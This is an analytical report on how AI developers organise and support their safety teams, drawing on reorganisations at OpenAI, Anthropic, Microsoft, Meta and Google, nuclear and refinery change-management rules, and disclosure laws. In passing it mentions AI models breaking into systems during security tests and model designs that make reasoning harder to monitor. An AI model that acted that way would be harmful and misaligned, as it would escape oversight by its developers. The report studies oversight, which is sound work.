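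Robinson's complaint was about culture and pace, though critics of the merger might cite him in support. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he felt he should have stayed to change the company's thinking, but had found this nearly impossible because everything moved so fast. Only about three months of his three and a half years there came after the merger, so most of what he described must have developed under earlier reporting lines.

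Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter includes long extracts from the essay and replies to it. Achiam, the former head of Mission Alignment, agreed that AI had not adopted enough safety engineering from other fields. Brundage regretted helping to spread the idea of learning through successive releases. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" disagreed, calling the approach a massive success and arguing that if it had become too dangerous, people would have learned this from the releases. Hiring aviation specialists might well help, but Boeing and NASA had plenty of them and still needed to work out who would listen to them.

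OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could manage, and paused training or withheld models when necessary. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* adds that the company was expanding its work with outside evaluators and its real-time monitoring. Robinson and the company could both be right, because a developer can stop its most alarming model and still take too little care with the others.

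OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn is more relevant to whether safety staff are protected. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* names them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal design of its models, and its security staff examined their phones. The three had been raising concerns about new designs that might make a model's reasoning harder for people to follow. They said they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

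An independent reporting line might have brought someone with no stake in the new designs into the discussion before the company decided, though it would not have excused a breach of confidentiality. There is no account of what part, if any, the researchers' managers played, so the dismissals do not show whether the merger had made safety staff's jobs less secure.

### Anthropic moves people into safety

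On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that described a change in the opposite direction. Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that the company was now transferring more than 100 others, some of them senior technical leaders.

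The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. Six weeks before training may be more useful to a safety team than six weeks before a launch, because the model's design can still change.

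A less conspicuous measure is to give safety staff earlier access to new models. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day waiting period after training each model more capable than its predecessors, during which nobody may use the new model for research that makes future models more capable. People who work on safety and security may use it as soon as Anthropic clears it for internal use, so for the rest of the 14 days they would have a better tool than the colleagues whose work they check.

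These are real resources, and Anthropic provided them without announcing a new reporting line for its safety function. A chief executive who wants to expand safety work can do so in a week. Hopkins argues mainly for structural changes, but he too thinks that people make no progress without support from top management.

The essay and the reports on it give the number of people Anthropic moved, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many already did this work and how much there was to do. Mathur reports that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, so much of the transferred employees' work may be fixing such issues. The reports also don't say who will write these employees' appraisals or whether they will return to their old teams in January. Someone who expects to return to model training in two months has more reason to avoid upsetting its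 managers than someone who has left for good.

An executive can withdraw support that rests only on an executive's decision. Suppose the drone company's chief executive lends the safety team 30 engineers after a crash. The next chief executive can recall them with an email, but if she also gave the team a budget for 30 more posts, he would have to abolish those posts. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public on 19 November, so it could afford to be generous at the time of the announcement. Its generosity will be better tested when money or computing power is scarce.

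### Changes in titles and changes in resources

Most reports about these moves give the manager's new title. Fewer give anything that a safety team could use.

| Move | Title or reporting line | Documented change in resources |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, May 2024 | Researchers joined the wider research organisation | Reported shortage of computing power, before the move |
| AGI Readiness, October 2024 | Team ended, part of its work to the chief economist | None published |
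| Safety governance, spring 2025 | One committee for decisions, several teams for the work | Reported cut in testing time, which OpenAI called unfair |
| Mission Alignment, February 2026 | Leader became chief futurist | Leader lost the team |
| Safety and research, July 2026 | Safety teams under a vice-president of research and safety | None published |
| Preparedness, July 2026 | Subject leaders under the head of safety | None published |
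| Anthropic, by November 2026 | No new reporting line announced | More than 100 extra staff after an earlier transfer of dozens, and a delay of at least six weeks |

Resources may have changed even where the entry is "none published". For example, OpenAI may have given its safety teams more or less computing power after the merger. People who argue about whether the July moves weakened safety rely mainly on the middle column. That column is weak evidence, because the Superalignment team had a co-founder at its head and a public pledge, and still appears to have been short of computing power.

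Smaller departures are even harder to interpret. Chloé Bakalar, who left OpenAI in 2026 after less than a year, was reportedly its only dedicated ethicist, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*. If so, her resignation left the company with no dedicated ethicist, even though it had not moved anyone to another team.

### Earlier teams at Microsoft, Meta and Google

Large technology companies had made similar moves before, mostly with teams that worked on unfair or harmful uses of AI rather than on catastrophic risks. The best-documented case involved Microsoft's ethics and society team, which helped designers apply the company's principles to products. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in the newsletter Platformer in March 2023 that the team had about 30 members in 2020, before Microsoft moved most of them to other teams that October and left about seven. Microsoft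 dismissed the rest in March 2023.

According to Platformer, a Microsoft vice-president told the team during the 2020 reorganisation that senior executives wanted new AI models in customers' hands very quickly. He also said the work would continue, because product teams would do more of it themselves. OpenAI made the same case for embedding six years later. The argument may have been sincere, and some of the people who moved presumably went on doing useful work. The seven who stayed found it hard to carry out their plans, and their team was now small enough to remove without difficulty.

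Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which set rules for the whole company. Microsoft later reported that more than 400 people worked on responsible AI, over half of them full-time. It may therefore have increased its total effort while closing the team that worked most directly with designers, but the headcount does not show whether the people counted could change a product.

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, and most of its members joined the group that built generative AI products. Google split its Responsible Innovation team, which checked projects against the company's AI principles, after the team's leader left her post. WIRED reported the change in January 2024. Both companies said the work would continue.

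*Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang, Cramer and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 26 people who worked on responsible AI in industry. Their organisations mostly reacted to problems instead of looking for them early, and bad publicity was a common reason to act. People often did this work on top of their official jobs, with no reward for it in their appraisals. In such a company, a specialist embedded with the designers would have no time set aside to warn them about problems, despite working beside them every day.

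For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin, Smart and colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They found that companies hindered this work by organising around product launches, rewarding what they could measure, and reorganising teams often. When teams were reorganised, the workers lost knowledge and relationships that they relied on to get anything done. Workers also took personal risks when they raised a problem, and those from marginalised groups took greater risks.

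The finding about reorganisation also applies when the safety team itself is unchanged. Suppose the drone company's safety head has spent a year persuading the software manager to send her every failed test. If the company then merges the software and navigation groups under a new manager who has never heard of the arrangement, she keeps her title, budget and staff but must start again. A review that compared only her own position before and after the merger would miss this loss. At a company that changes its product teams every few months, she may never have time to establish such an arrangement.

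Neither study can show that closing a team made products worse, because the researchers asked people about their work and did not compare companies. Later events have not settled the question either. KTVU lists break-ins by both Meta's and Google's models during security tests in 2026, but the teams that these companies broke up had dealt with different risks. Google disclosed the break-ins by its models only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them, which is better evidence about its openness in 2026 than about a reorganisation two years earlier.

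### The US evaluation centre

The US government tests AI models through a small division of the Commerce Department, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, November 2026) describes a request that the center's officials report informally to a White House office. It relies on two former government officials who declined to be named. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions.

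This looks like a dotted-line reporting relationship, since nothing in the account suggests that the Commerce Department has lost control of the centre's budget. Supporters of the arrangement say closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, both of which it could use. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Critics fear that the White House could change or soften the centre's findings to suit the AI companies. The White House has no model to launch, but it has said that it wants the United States to keep its lead in AI, and people with that goal may not welcome a report that an American model is dangerous. NASA's wish to keep two companies able to carry astronauts similarly affected its judgement of Starliner, without anyone needing to order a false report. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal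 policy institute, also worries that officials will treat model safety as a national security matter and therefore keep it secret.

Several of the centre's problems predate the new arrangement. The government hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has filled in since. The centre had also stopped publishing its test reports by August, when members of Congress began asking why. The request to report to the White House came later and was still recent in November. If the centre continues to publish no reports, that alone will not show that the White House stopped it.

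A larger budget, a permanent director or a published report criticising a leading American model would be stronger evidence for the people who expected closeness to help. If the centre got more money but published no such report, it would have gained resources and lost some of its independence, and both sides would have been partly right. GAO pointed out that at the Department of Energy, the safety chief's good access to the Secretary depended on who the Secretary was. The evaluators' link to the White House is informal, so it could likewise end when the officials who asked for it leave, and outsiders may find no written record of which findings the two offices discussed.

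## How an organisation can review and track a move

An organisation that plans to move its safety team can record the staff numbers and computing power that public accounts usually leave out, provided it starts before the move. Companies that run hazardous sites have a procedure, called management of organisational change, for assessing how a reorganisation will affect safety before it happens and checking the effects afterwards.

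In 1992, fires killed five employees at the Hickson & Welch chemical works in Castleford, England, while workers were cleaning potentially unstable sludge out of a vessel. Because of a recent reorganisation, inexperienced team leaders who reported to an overworked area manager had organised the cleaning. *Organisational change and major accident hazards*, a 2003 note from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), includes the case. In HSE's experience, companies often analysed organisational changes less thoroughly than changes to plant. For example, such a company might require a signed safety assessment to replace a valve but not to change who the valve inspector reports to.

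### What the rules require

British nuclear companies operate under licences. Licence Condition 36 requires a company to keep enough money and people to run its site safely, and to control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety. The company must grade such changes by their importance for safety and document why each is safe. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can order the company to halt a change, and the company then needs ONR's consent to resume it. ONR expects to use this power rarely, according to its guide for inspectors, *Organisational change* (2024).

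The risky changes in the guide include downgrading the head of safety so that he or she no longer sits on the board or the executive team. ONR warns that the board could then lose "independent, authoritative advice". Inspectors also expect companies to assess changes to the board, since new directors may know less about nuclear safety than the people they replace.

California has had a narrower rule for oil refineries since October 2017. The rule, as published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, requires a refinery to appoint a team to assess the change before cutting staff, lowering employees' job classifications, changing shift lengths or increasing employees' responsibilities by 15% or more. It covers changes that last more than 90 days and affect operations, engineering, maintenance, health and safety or emergency response. The refinery manager, or someone the manager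 designates, must certify that the assessment is accurate.

A new reporting line is not on that list. If a refinery put its process safety manager under the head of production and kept the same staff and duties, the rule would not require an assessment. A British nuclear company would have to grade the same move, because Licence Condition 36 covers any structural change that may affect safety. HSE's note also covers changes to reporting relationships, but it is advice, not law.

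California's rule is also weaker on what happens after the assessment. Refineries must carry out the recommendations of hazard analyses and accident investigations unless they give specific written grounds for refusing, such as a factual error. The provision does not list assessments of organisational change, so managers seem freer to set those aside. *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (California Department of Industrial Relations, 2025) proposes amendments to the rule but does not alter the section on organisational change. Under the proposal, employee participation in these assessments would count as effective if the refinery gave employees notice and considered their views, even if it rejected their recommendations. The state held a hearing in January 2026, and by July the department had listed no date for the amendments to take effect.

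### The steps, applied to a safety team

If the drone company wanted to move its twelve safety staff from the general counsel to the head of engineering, it would first record its current arrangements. British nuclear companies keep a "nuclear baseline", a record of the structure, posts and skills they need to operate safely, and compare each proposed change with it. ONR tells inspectors to check that a company has justified its present size and structure rather than assumed they are adequate. If twelve people were already too few, the drone company would miss the problem by checking only whether the team had shrunk.

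The record also has to include work that isn't in anyone's job description. HSE recommends listing every task each person does, how long it takes and any role they have in an emergency, then identifying who will do that work in the new organisation. The drone company might learn this way that one safety engineer reads customer complaints on Friday afternoons because she once found a battery fault by doing so. NASA eliminated its Crew Safety Panel in a merger without assigning the panel's work to anyone, and a list like this could have exposed the gap.

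The company then grades the change. British nuclear companies usually have four categories, and ONR gives examples of each.

| Category | Possible effect if the company plans or carries out the change badly | Example | Before the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major reduction in nuclear safety | Sale of a licensed site | ONR must agree |
| 2 | Significant reduction | Significant cut to a team with a safety role | ONR gets at least 20 working days' notice and can require its agreement |
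| 3 | Minor reduction | Transfer of responsibilities between departments | The company enters the change in a register that ONR can sample |
| 4 | Little or none | Staff leave when their project ends | The same as for category 3 |

The company must choose the category without counting the safeguards it plans. Otherwise the head of engineering could promise the safety team a secondary reporting line to the chief executive and use that promise to call the move minor. The drone company's move resembles the example in category 3, but it also resembles one in category 2, a significant transfer of key safety responsibilities. ONR expects companies to put borderline changes in the more serious category.

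A manager has an incentive to argue for the lower category, because the person who proposes a category 3 change can usually approve it too, once somebody independent has checked the category. A category 2 change needs approval from someone who fully understands its implications, probably a more senior manager. A company can also avoid scrutiny by splitting a large change into small ones, which ONR calls "salami slicing". The drone company might move four safety staff in March and six in June, then leave the safety head's post empty in September. To catch this, inspectors look for linked entries in the register. For the same reason, OpenAI's successive changes to its Preparedness work would deserve to be assessed as a series, even if each looked small.

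The next step is to assess what the company could lose, both during the move and after it. HSE suggests working through emergencies as well as listing tasks. For a safety team, a useful scenario is a failed test on the day before a launch. The safety head used to call the general counsel, who has no launch date to meet, but after the move she would call the person who promised the date. The company needs to decide whom she calls if he refuses to delay the launch. ONR considers an adequate assessment unlikely in many cases unless the company consults the staff it plans to move, because they know what their work involves.

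Someone independent then reviews the plan. HSE recommends this because enthusiasm for a plan, budget pressure or overwork can make it hard for managers to be objective. For the most important changes, British nuclear companies also take advice from a nuclear safety committee. The safety team is the usual reviewer, but it is unsuitable when it is the team being moved. Its members may exaggerate the danger to keep their present boss, or play it down because their future boss will read the review. The drone company would do better to ask its internal auditors or an outside specialist.

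A company can make a large change in stages, pausing at hold points until it has met stated conditions. At the drone company, the safety staff might move their desks first while the general counsel still sets their pay. Control over their pay would move six months later, and only if they had the data access engineering had promised. Where a mistake could have serious consequences, ONR suggests keeping the ability to reverse the change for a while. The drone company could do this by keeping the team's separate budget and the general counsel's authority to manage it.

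Finally, the company checks the result. HSE advises planning reviews because the effects of a change may not appear for six months to a year, and it wants measurement to start beforehand to provide a baseline. Both regulators prefer early signs of trouble, such as overtime and maintenance backlogs, to accident counts. An accident count could stay at zero for years after a safety team had lost its influence.

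### Whether the procedure works

Much of the case for the procedure comes from accidents at companies that did not follow it. The Energy Institute's *Managing major accident hazard risks (people, plant and environment) during organisational change* (2020), a guide from the energy industry's professional body, describes five of them. In 1998, an explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, killed two workers and injured eight. In the previous five years, the company had cut supervisors and associated staff from 25 to 17 and maintenance staff from 67 to 58, and moved the plant's engineers to Melbourne. It did not assess the risks of any of these changes.

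The official inquiry into Longford called a link between the missing assessment and the accident "hard to evaluate", but said that an assessment "may have exposed" weaknesses in training, procedures and operators' knowledge. Esso would still have needed to act on any weaknesses it exposed. At Texas City, BP assessed many reorganisations only informally, and the Energy Institute notes that the company also failed to properly implement the findings of the assessments it did complete.

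Accident reports, like Hopkins's cases, leave out companies that skipped the assessment and had no accident. A before-and-after study of California's refineries would struggle to isolate the assessment's effect, because the 2017 rule introduced many other safety requirements at the same time. ONR could run a fairer test by choosing at random which lower-category changes in companies' registers to examine before they take effect. It could later compare backlogs, vacancies and unfinished actions between the changes it examined and those it did not.

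The Energy Institute lists common failures that can occur even where a procedure exists. Managers may call a change an office relocation and so never assess it, although it separates technicians from their team. They may examine only routine work and discover two years later that nobody can handle a rare problem. Some use consultation to win support for a plan they have already settled. Others dismiss a concern because nobody can prove harm soon after the change, although such harm often takes longer to appear.

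The procedure also delays good changes. A notice period of 20 working days would have made Anthropic wait about a month before moving more than a hundred people into safety and security work. A company could reasonably start a temporary move like this immediately and assess it as it proceeds, since the main danger is to the teams that lose people.

Whether or not the procedure prevents accidents, it records how much support a safety team had before the move. Without that record, nobody can say later whether support rose or fell. This was one of the difficulties at Metro, where the audit gave no yearly staff numbers, and it remains one at OpenAI.

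### Measures of support

A company that tracks a move needs at least one measure for each part of support, because the team can gain attention while losing authority. The company should also record the team's reporting level, but as a measure of position rather than support.

| What it concerns | Measure | How it can mislead, or how people can game it | A check on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Reporting level | It stays the same if the new manager has a launch date to meet | Find out what earns that manager a bonus |
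| Attention | Hours a month with the chief executive | A crisis raises it, and so does a long meeting about something else | Count the decisions that followed |
| Resources | Share of budget, staff and computing power | Managers can relabel ordinary engineers as safety staff | List people by name and use machine logs |
| Resources | Requests granted, and days to a decision | Staff stop asking for what they expect to be refused | Log requests when staff first raise them |
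| Authority | Concerns escalated, and the share upheld | A low number can mean safe work or frightened staff | Ask staff in confidence what they dropped |
| Authority | Safety findings closed on time | Managers extend the deadline or close a finding on a promise | Inspect a random sample of closed findings |
| Authority | Waivers of safety requirements | The number falls if the company weakens the requirement | Count changes to requirements too |
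| Protection | Departures from the team | Unhappy staff may stay for their shares, and contented staff may leave for better pay | Compare with other teams, and have an outsider interview leavers |

The average number of days to a decision can be especially misleading because it leaves out requests that are still waiting. Suppose a manager answers six requests in three days each and leaves four unanswered for two months. The average is still three days, so the company should also report the age of unanswered requests.

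British regulators of major-hazard sites use the COMAH Competent Authorities' *Major Hazard Leadership Intervention Tool* when they question senior managers. For safety findings, it recommends that leaders randomly pick actions marked as complete, check that they were finished, and ask whether they were the right actions. This takes an afternoon, and staff cannot easily prepare for it. The organisation should also check how old its waivers are, since a steady total can hide old ones that nobody has reviewed, as happened at NASA.

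Paying managers a bonus for good results on these measures would probably make them unreliable. A research head whose pay depended on the share of the evaluators' requests he granted could ask them to submit only requests he had already agreed to. The share would reach 100%, but the evaluators might have less computing power than before.

Someone who knows the work also needs to interpret the measures. ONR's *LC 36*, its 2026 guide to inspecting compliance with the licence condition, tells inspectors to check that managers combine figures with audits and other qualitative evidence. Even when every post is filled, the people in them must realistically be able to do the job. Inspectors also look for the cultural "warning flags" listed in ONR's *Organisational culture guide for inspectors*. One is "impaired sharing and isolationism", which a safety team might notice long before it appeared in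 any count.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI developer moves its evaluation team under the head of research. It compares the six months before the move with months seven to twelve after it. As a control, it uses a security team that made similar requests for computing power but did not move.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation staff | 20 | 24 |
| Research staff | 400 | 800 |
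| Evaluation staff as a share of research staff | 5% | 3% |
| Evaluation team's computing requests granted | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Security team's computing requests granted | 90% | 80% |

The head of research could truthfully announce that the evaluation team had grown by 20%, from 20 people to 24, even though it had shrunk by 40% relative to research. The team would need 40 people to regain its old ratio.

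Who has the better argument depends on what creates work for evaluators. If the company tested four models before the move and five afterwards, staff per model fell only from 5 to 4.8. But if the number of models doubled along with the number of researchers, the team is badly stretched. The company should also check whether the ratio was already falling before the move.

The share of requests granted fell by 30 percentage points for the evaluators and by 10 for the security team. If a shortage of computing power affected both teams equally, it accounts for 10 of the evaluators' 30 points. The remaining 20 points are a better estimate of the move's effect than the full 30, but using them assumes that both teams' shares would have changed by the same amount without the move. That assumption would be wrong if security had just become the company's main worry, or if the head of research had given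 the evaluators' computing time to the security team.

Twenty requests are also very few. Of the ten requests in each period, one was refused before the move and four after it. If the 20 outcomes were shuffled and dealt at random, ten to each period, the five refusals would split at least this unevenly, in either direction, about 30% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided *p* = 0.30). The fall from nine granted requests to six could therefore easily be chance. But a real effect of this size would often produce the same result, so the test does not rule one out.

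The comparison with the security team is even less certain. If that team also made ten requests in each period, its ten-point fall amounts to one request. A rough 95% interval for the 20-point difference would then run from 27 points in the evaluators' favour to 67 points against them.

Longer records help a great deal if the shares stay the same.

| Requests in each period | Refused before | Refused after | Two-sided *p* |
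|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 2 | 8 | 0.06 |
| 40 | 4 | 16 | 0.004 |

At ten requests every six months, the company would need records from two years before the move and two years after it to reach the last row. Other things would change in that time, perhaps including who heads research. The test also treats requests as independent. If all 16 later refusals came from one dispute over one model, the company would learn little more from them than from a single refusal.

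A case review can help much sooner. Reviewers would read the four refused requests and find out who refused each one, why, and which test did not take place. They might find that one request duplicated another and that two fell in a week when the machines were down for everybody. The fourth might have been for a test that could have delayed a launch, and the head of research might have refused it three days before the launch date. That refusal is by far the most worrying, but the share of requests granted counts all four equally.

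Reviewers should also read the granted requests, because a manager can grant a request after the launch it concerned or supply only a tenth of the computing time requested. They could also ask an outside specialist to judge which requests deserved approval, with the dates and managers' names removed. If the specialist would have refused the same four, the fall probably reflects weaker requests. If the specialist would have granted all four, the company has a reason for concern that the *p*-value alone could not provide.

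### Who should hold the data and when to reverse

The head of research should not hold these records, since they help others judge his decisions. The safety head also has an interest in what they show. Internal audit is a better choice in most companies because it reports to the board. It could take computing hours directly from the machine logs and staff numbers from the payroll, and give both managers a copy to comment on. Reports of escalated concerns need more protection, because in a team of 24 people a colleague can often guess who raised a concern. The company may also have to disclose some of this information to regulators or the public.

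Audit should fix the definitions before the move. Otherwise, someone may later count the people who write the model's user manual as "evaluation staff". HSE suggests that the senior manager who championed the change should lead the later review, possibly with independent reviewers. That manager knows the change well but will rarely want to call it a mistake. For a safety team, it seems wiser for the independent reviewers to lead and for the board to decide how to act on their findings.

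The board should also agree beforehand what would make it reverse the move, while nobody has a result to defend. A *p*-value below 0.05 would often take years to reach, but a weaker signal can trigger a case review, which takes little effort. For example, the company could review the cases whenever managers grant six or fewer of ten requests. If the evaluators' true chance of approval is 80%, like the security team's, this rule will cause an unnecessary review about 12% of the time. If their chance has fallen to 60%, it will cause a review about 62% of the time. Because the rule will miss more than a third of such falls, the company should apply it every six months and combine it with other measures.

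Some single events justify restoring the old reporting line at once, while the reviewers investigate. One is a manager with a launch date overruling a stop without giving a signed reason. Another is a pay cut or dismissal for someone who escalated a concern, if nobody outside the reporting line reviewed the penalty. If support declines more slowly, the board could reverse the move if the team's share of computing power stayed below an agreed floor for two periods, the comparison team had no similar fall, and the case review found that refused requests had left important tests undone.

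The company can also require the people who want the move to justify it. ONR's guidance allows temporary changes with a fixed duration, review dates and an exit strategy. The company could approve the merger for twelve months, after which the evaluators would return to their old reporting line unless the board voted to keep the new one. The head of research would then have a reason to keep good records, because missing data would weaken his case for the merger.

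Reversing a move is another reorganisation, and a company can reorganise too often, as Metro did with six in about five years. A partial reversal is often enough. The evaluators can keep their desks among the researchers while control of their pay and budget returns to a manager with no launch deadline. Reversal is the wrong remedy if the reporting position did not cause the problem. If the evaluation team fell behind because the company hired 400 researchers, the team needs 16 more people, and the board would have to pay for them wherever the team reports.

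## What regulators, auditors and the public can see at AI developers

A company that tracks its safety team's staff and computing power usually keeps the records private. Outsiders see them only if a law or contract requires disclosure or someone leaks them. Bank regulators have gone further than most by prescribing reporting lines.

### A reporting line fixed by law

The Federal Reserve's *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023) apply to bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets. Such a company must appoint a chief risk officer who reports directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The officer's pay must be consistent with assessing the company's risks objectively. The committee must work only on risk management, and it must meet and receive a report from the risk officer at least once a quarter. Its chair cannot have worked for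 the company in the previous three years. Chambers' *Banking Regulation 2025* (2025) lists the dual reporting line among the current requirements.

The rule requires both of the reporting lines that Aebi and colleagues linked to opposite results in the financial crisis. This gives the risk officer regular access to the chief executive and a way to bypass him. However, the rule sets no minimum budget or staff for the risk function and no deadline for replacing a risk officer who leaves.

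Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies in California, failed in March 2023. Its chief risk officer had left around April 2022, just as interest rates were starting to rise, and the bank took almost a year to find a replacement, according to Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse*. The Independent reported that the bank was growing quickly during the vacancy, and that its executives' pay depended on short-term profits and the share price, not on risk management. An organisation chart could still have shown the post in the right place while it was vacant.

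The vacancy's effect is hard to judge. The Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" and blamed senior leaders for mishandling basic risks and the board for not holding them to account. Those leaders and directors had also left the post empty, so the vacancy may have reflected weak support for risk management as much as it contributed to the collapse.

In announcing the review, the Federal Reserve (2023) acknowledged that its supervisors had identified vulnerabilities at the bank but had not done enough to get them fixed. These supervisors had legal powers that nobody has over most AI developers. Giving outsiders more information about a safety team will not help much if those outsiders are reluctant to act on it.

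Giving the top risk officer a direct line to the board also does little for risk staff further down. Bank Director's *Do risk committees and chief risk officers make banks safer* points out that JPMorgan Chase had a board risk committee and a chief risk officer in 2012, when it lost $6 billion on trades run from London. The London office had its own risk officer and risk staff, and the bank's chief executive told the Senate that the office had misinformed senior management. The direct line to the board did not help because the facts had not been reported outside the London office.

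### What the AI rules require

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can meet these duties by signing a voluntary code of practice. Its drafters assumed that the safety chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Enforcement was due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

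Commitment 8 in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* comes closer than most AI rules to addressing management support. A company that signs must define who is responsible for overseeing, managing and checking its most serious risks, and give those people appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. "Appropriate" is open to interpretation, but a regulator could use this commitment to ask how many computing hours a safety team received. Outsiders never learned that figure for OpenAI's Superalignment team. Companies that sign must also record their key risk decisions and show the records to the EU's AI Office on request.

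The code also gives examples of a healthy risk culture: safety staff are independent enough to assess risks without bias, employees say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and managers act on the reports they receive. A company that ran such a survey before and after a reorganisation would have useful evidence about protection.

The code does not specifically require a developer to report that a safety team has moved, but a move can trigger other duties. Suppose a developer's published framework, the document that explains how it manages severe risks, says that the head of safety reports to the chief executive. If the company puts the head of research between them, it has to update the framework and record how and why it did so. It must then give the AI Office the full new version within five business days of approving it. But the code asks only for a high-level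 description of these processes. If the framework said only that "senior leadership" oversees safety, the company could make the same move without changing the framework and would have less to report.

Even the more precise company would be reporting a decision it had already made, whereas a British nuclear company must give its regulator at least 20 working days' notice of a significant change. The public would see at most a summary, from which the company may remove sensitive commercial information. The code requires the company to reassess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate. The code's examples of such reasons include serious incidents and new ways of developing models, but not reorganisations.

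California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers several topics, including internal governance. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The fine also gives developers a reason to promise less, for example by making no commitment about their safety team's reporting position.

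SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, but mainly those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If a merger gives a safety researcher mostly product work, the law may no longer clearly cover that person. California requires oil refineries to assess the effects of cutting staff in their safety departments before they do so, but SB 53 places no similar duty on AI developers.

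New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published safety plans. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, which does not include a change in whom the safety team reports to. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. Auditors who check only whether a company follows its own framework will learn about a reorganisation only if the framework describes the old structure.

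Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor who reported to such a committee would be well placed to track a safety team's budget and staff. But the accord is voluntary, so a company could appoint a weak auditor without breaking the law.

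None of these measures appears to require a developer to report a safety team's move as such. Congress could also override the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and federal pre-emption was still a proposal in October 2026. If Congress adopted it without a national requirement to publish frameworks, outsiders would lose one of the few documents in which a developer has to describe its governance.

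### What developers promise in writing

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, each from 0% (no mention) to 100%. One researcher scored governance, another scored the other three areas, and two more reviewed the results. The median total was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. A 2026 revision still bases Anthropic's score on its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, so that score is out of date.

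Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver did well on board risk committees, with 90% each, and nine of the twelve developers scored 10% or less. Eight scored zero for having an executive risk officer. Anthropic received 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include making sure enough resources go to carrying out the policy. The researchers could not tell whether this officer takes decisions or challenges them, which is the difference between the first and second lines in the three lines model.

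Seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA, scored zero on internal audit. They may still have internal auditors. Internal audit is standard at publicly listed companies, and Amazon almost certainly has a large department. Amazon scored zero because its framework does not mention internal audit, so outsiders have no assurance that its auditors ever look at AI risk.

A high score reflects only what a company has promised, not whether the promised processes are any good or whether the company follows them. OpenAI's 90% reflects a written power for its board to reverse management's decisions, and the researchers did not assess whether the board had used it. OpenAI's merger of safety with research in July 2026 would therefore not change its scores unless the company also rewrote its framework.

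The researchers' comparison of successive framework versions is more useful for detecting reorganisations. Google DeepMind's second framework named three internal councils that might review its decisions. The third replaced their names with "appropriate governance function", so Google could merge or abolish a council without contradicting the document. The change may have been harmless editing, but it removed the detail that would have let an outsider notice a reorganisation. Observers can find such changes by comparing versions, even if the company's changelog omits them.

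### Internal audit

A board has better access than any regulator, but most directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that developers should give their boards a second source of information. Executives would still report how large the risks are, and internal auditors, who answer to the board, would tell it how far to trust those assessments. The auditors would attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company follows its safety framework or only completes the paperwork. An employee who feared reprisals from a research head could also take a concern to the auditors without revealing secrets outside the company.

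Schuett acknowledges that internal audit would slow down model releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before it released GPT-4. He thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of OpenAI's methods, and that repeating the work could have taken further weeks or months. He considers such a delay good for society and perhaps for the company, but a head of research with a launch date to meet may disagree and be slow to answer the auditors' questions.

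A more serious limit is that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. Norman and colleagues' experiment also suggests that reporting to the board can make auditors more guarded. Schuett recommends outside auditors and red teams as a complement. He also expects a shortage of people who understand both auditing and advanced AI. An auditor who doesn't understand an evaluation has to accept the evaluators' or the research head's account of it.

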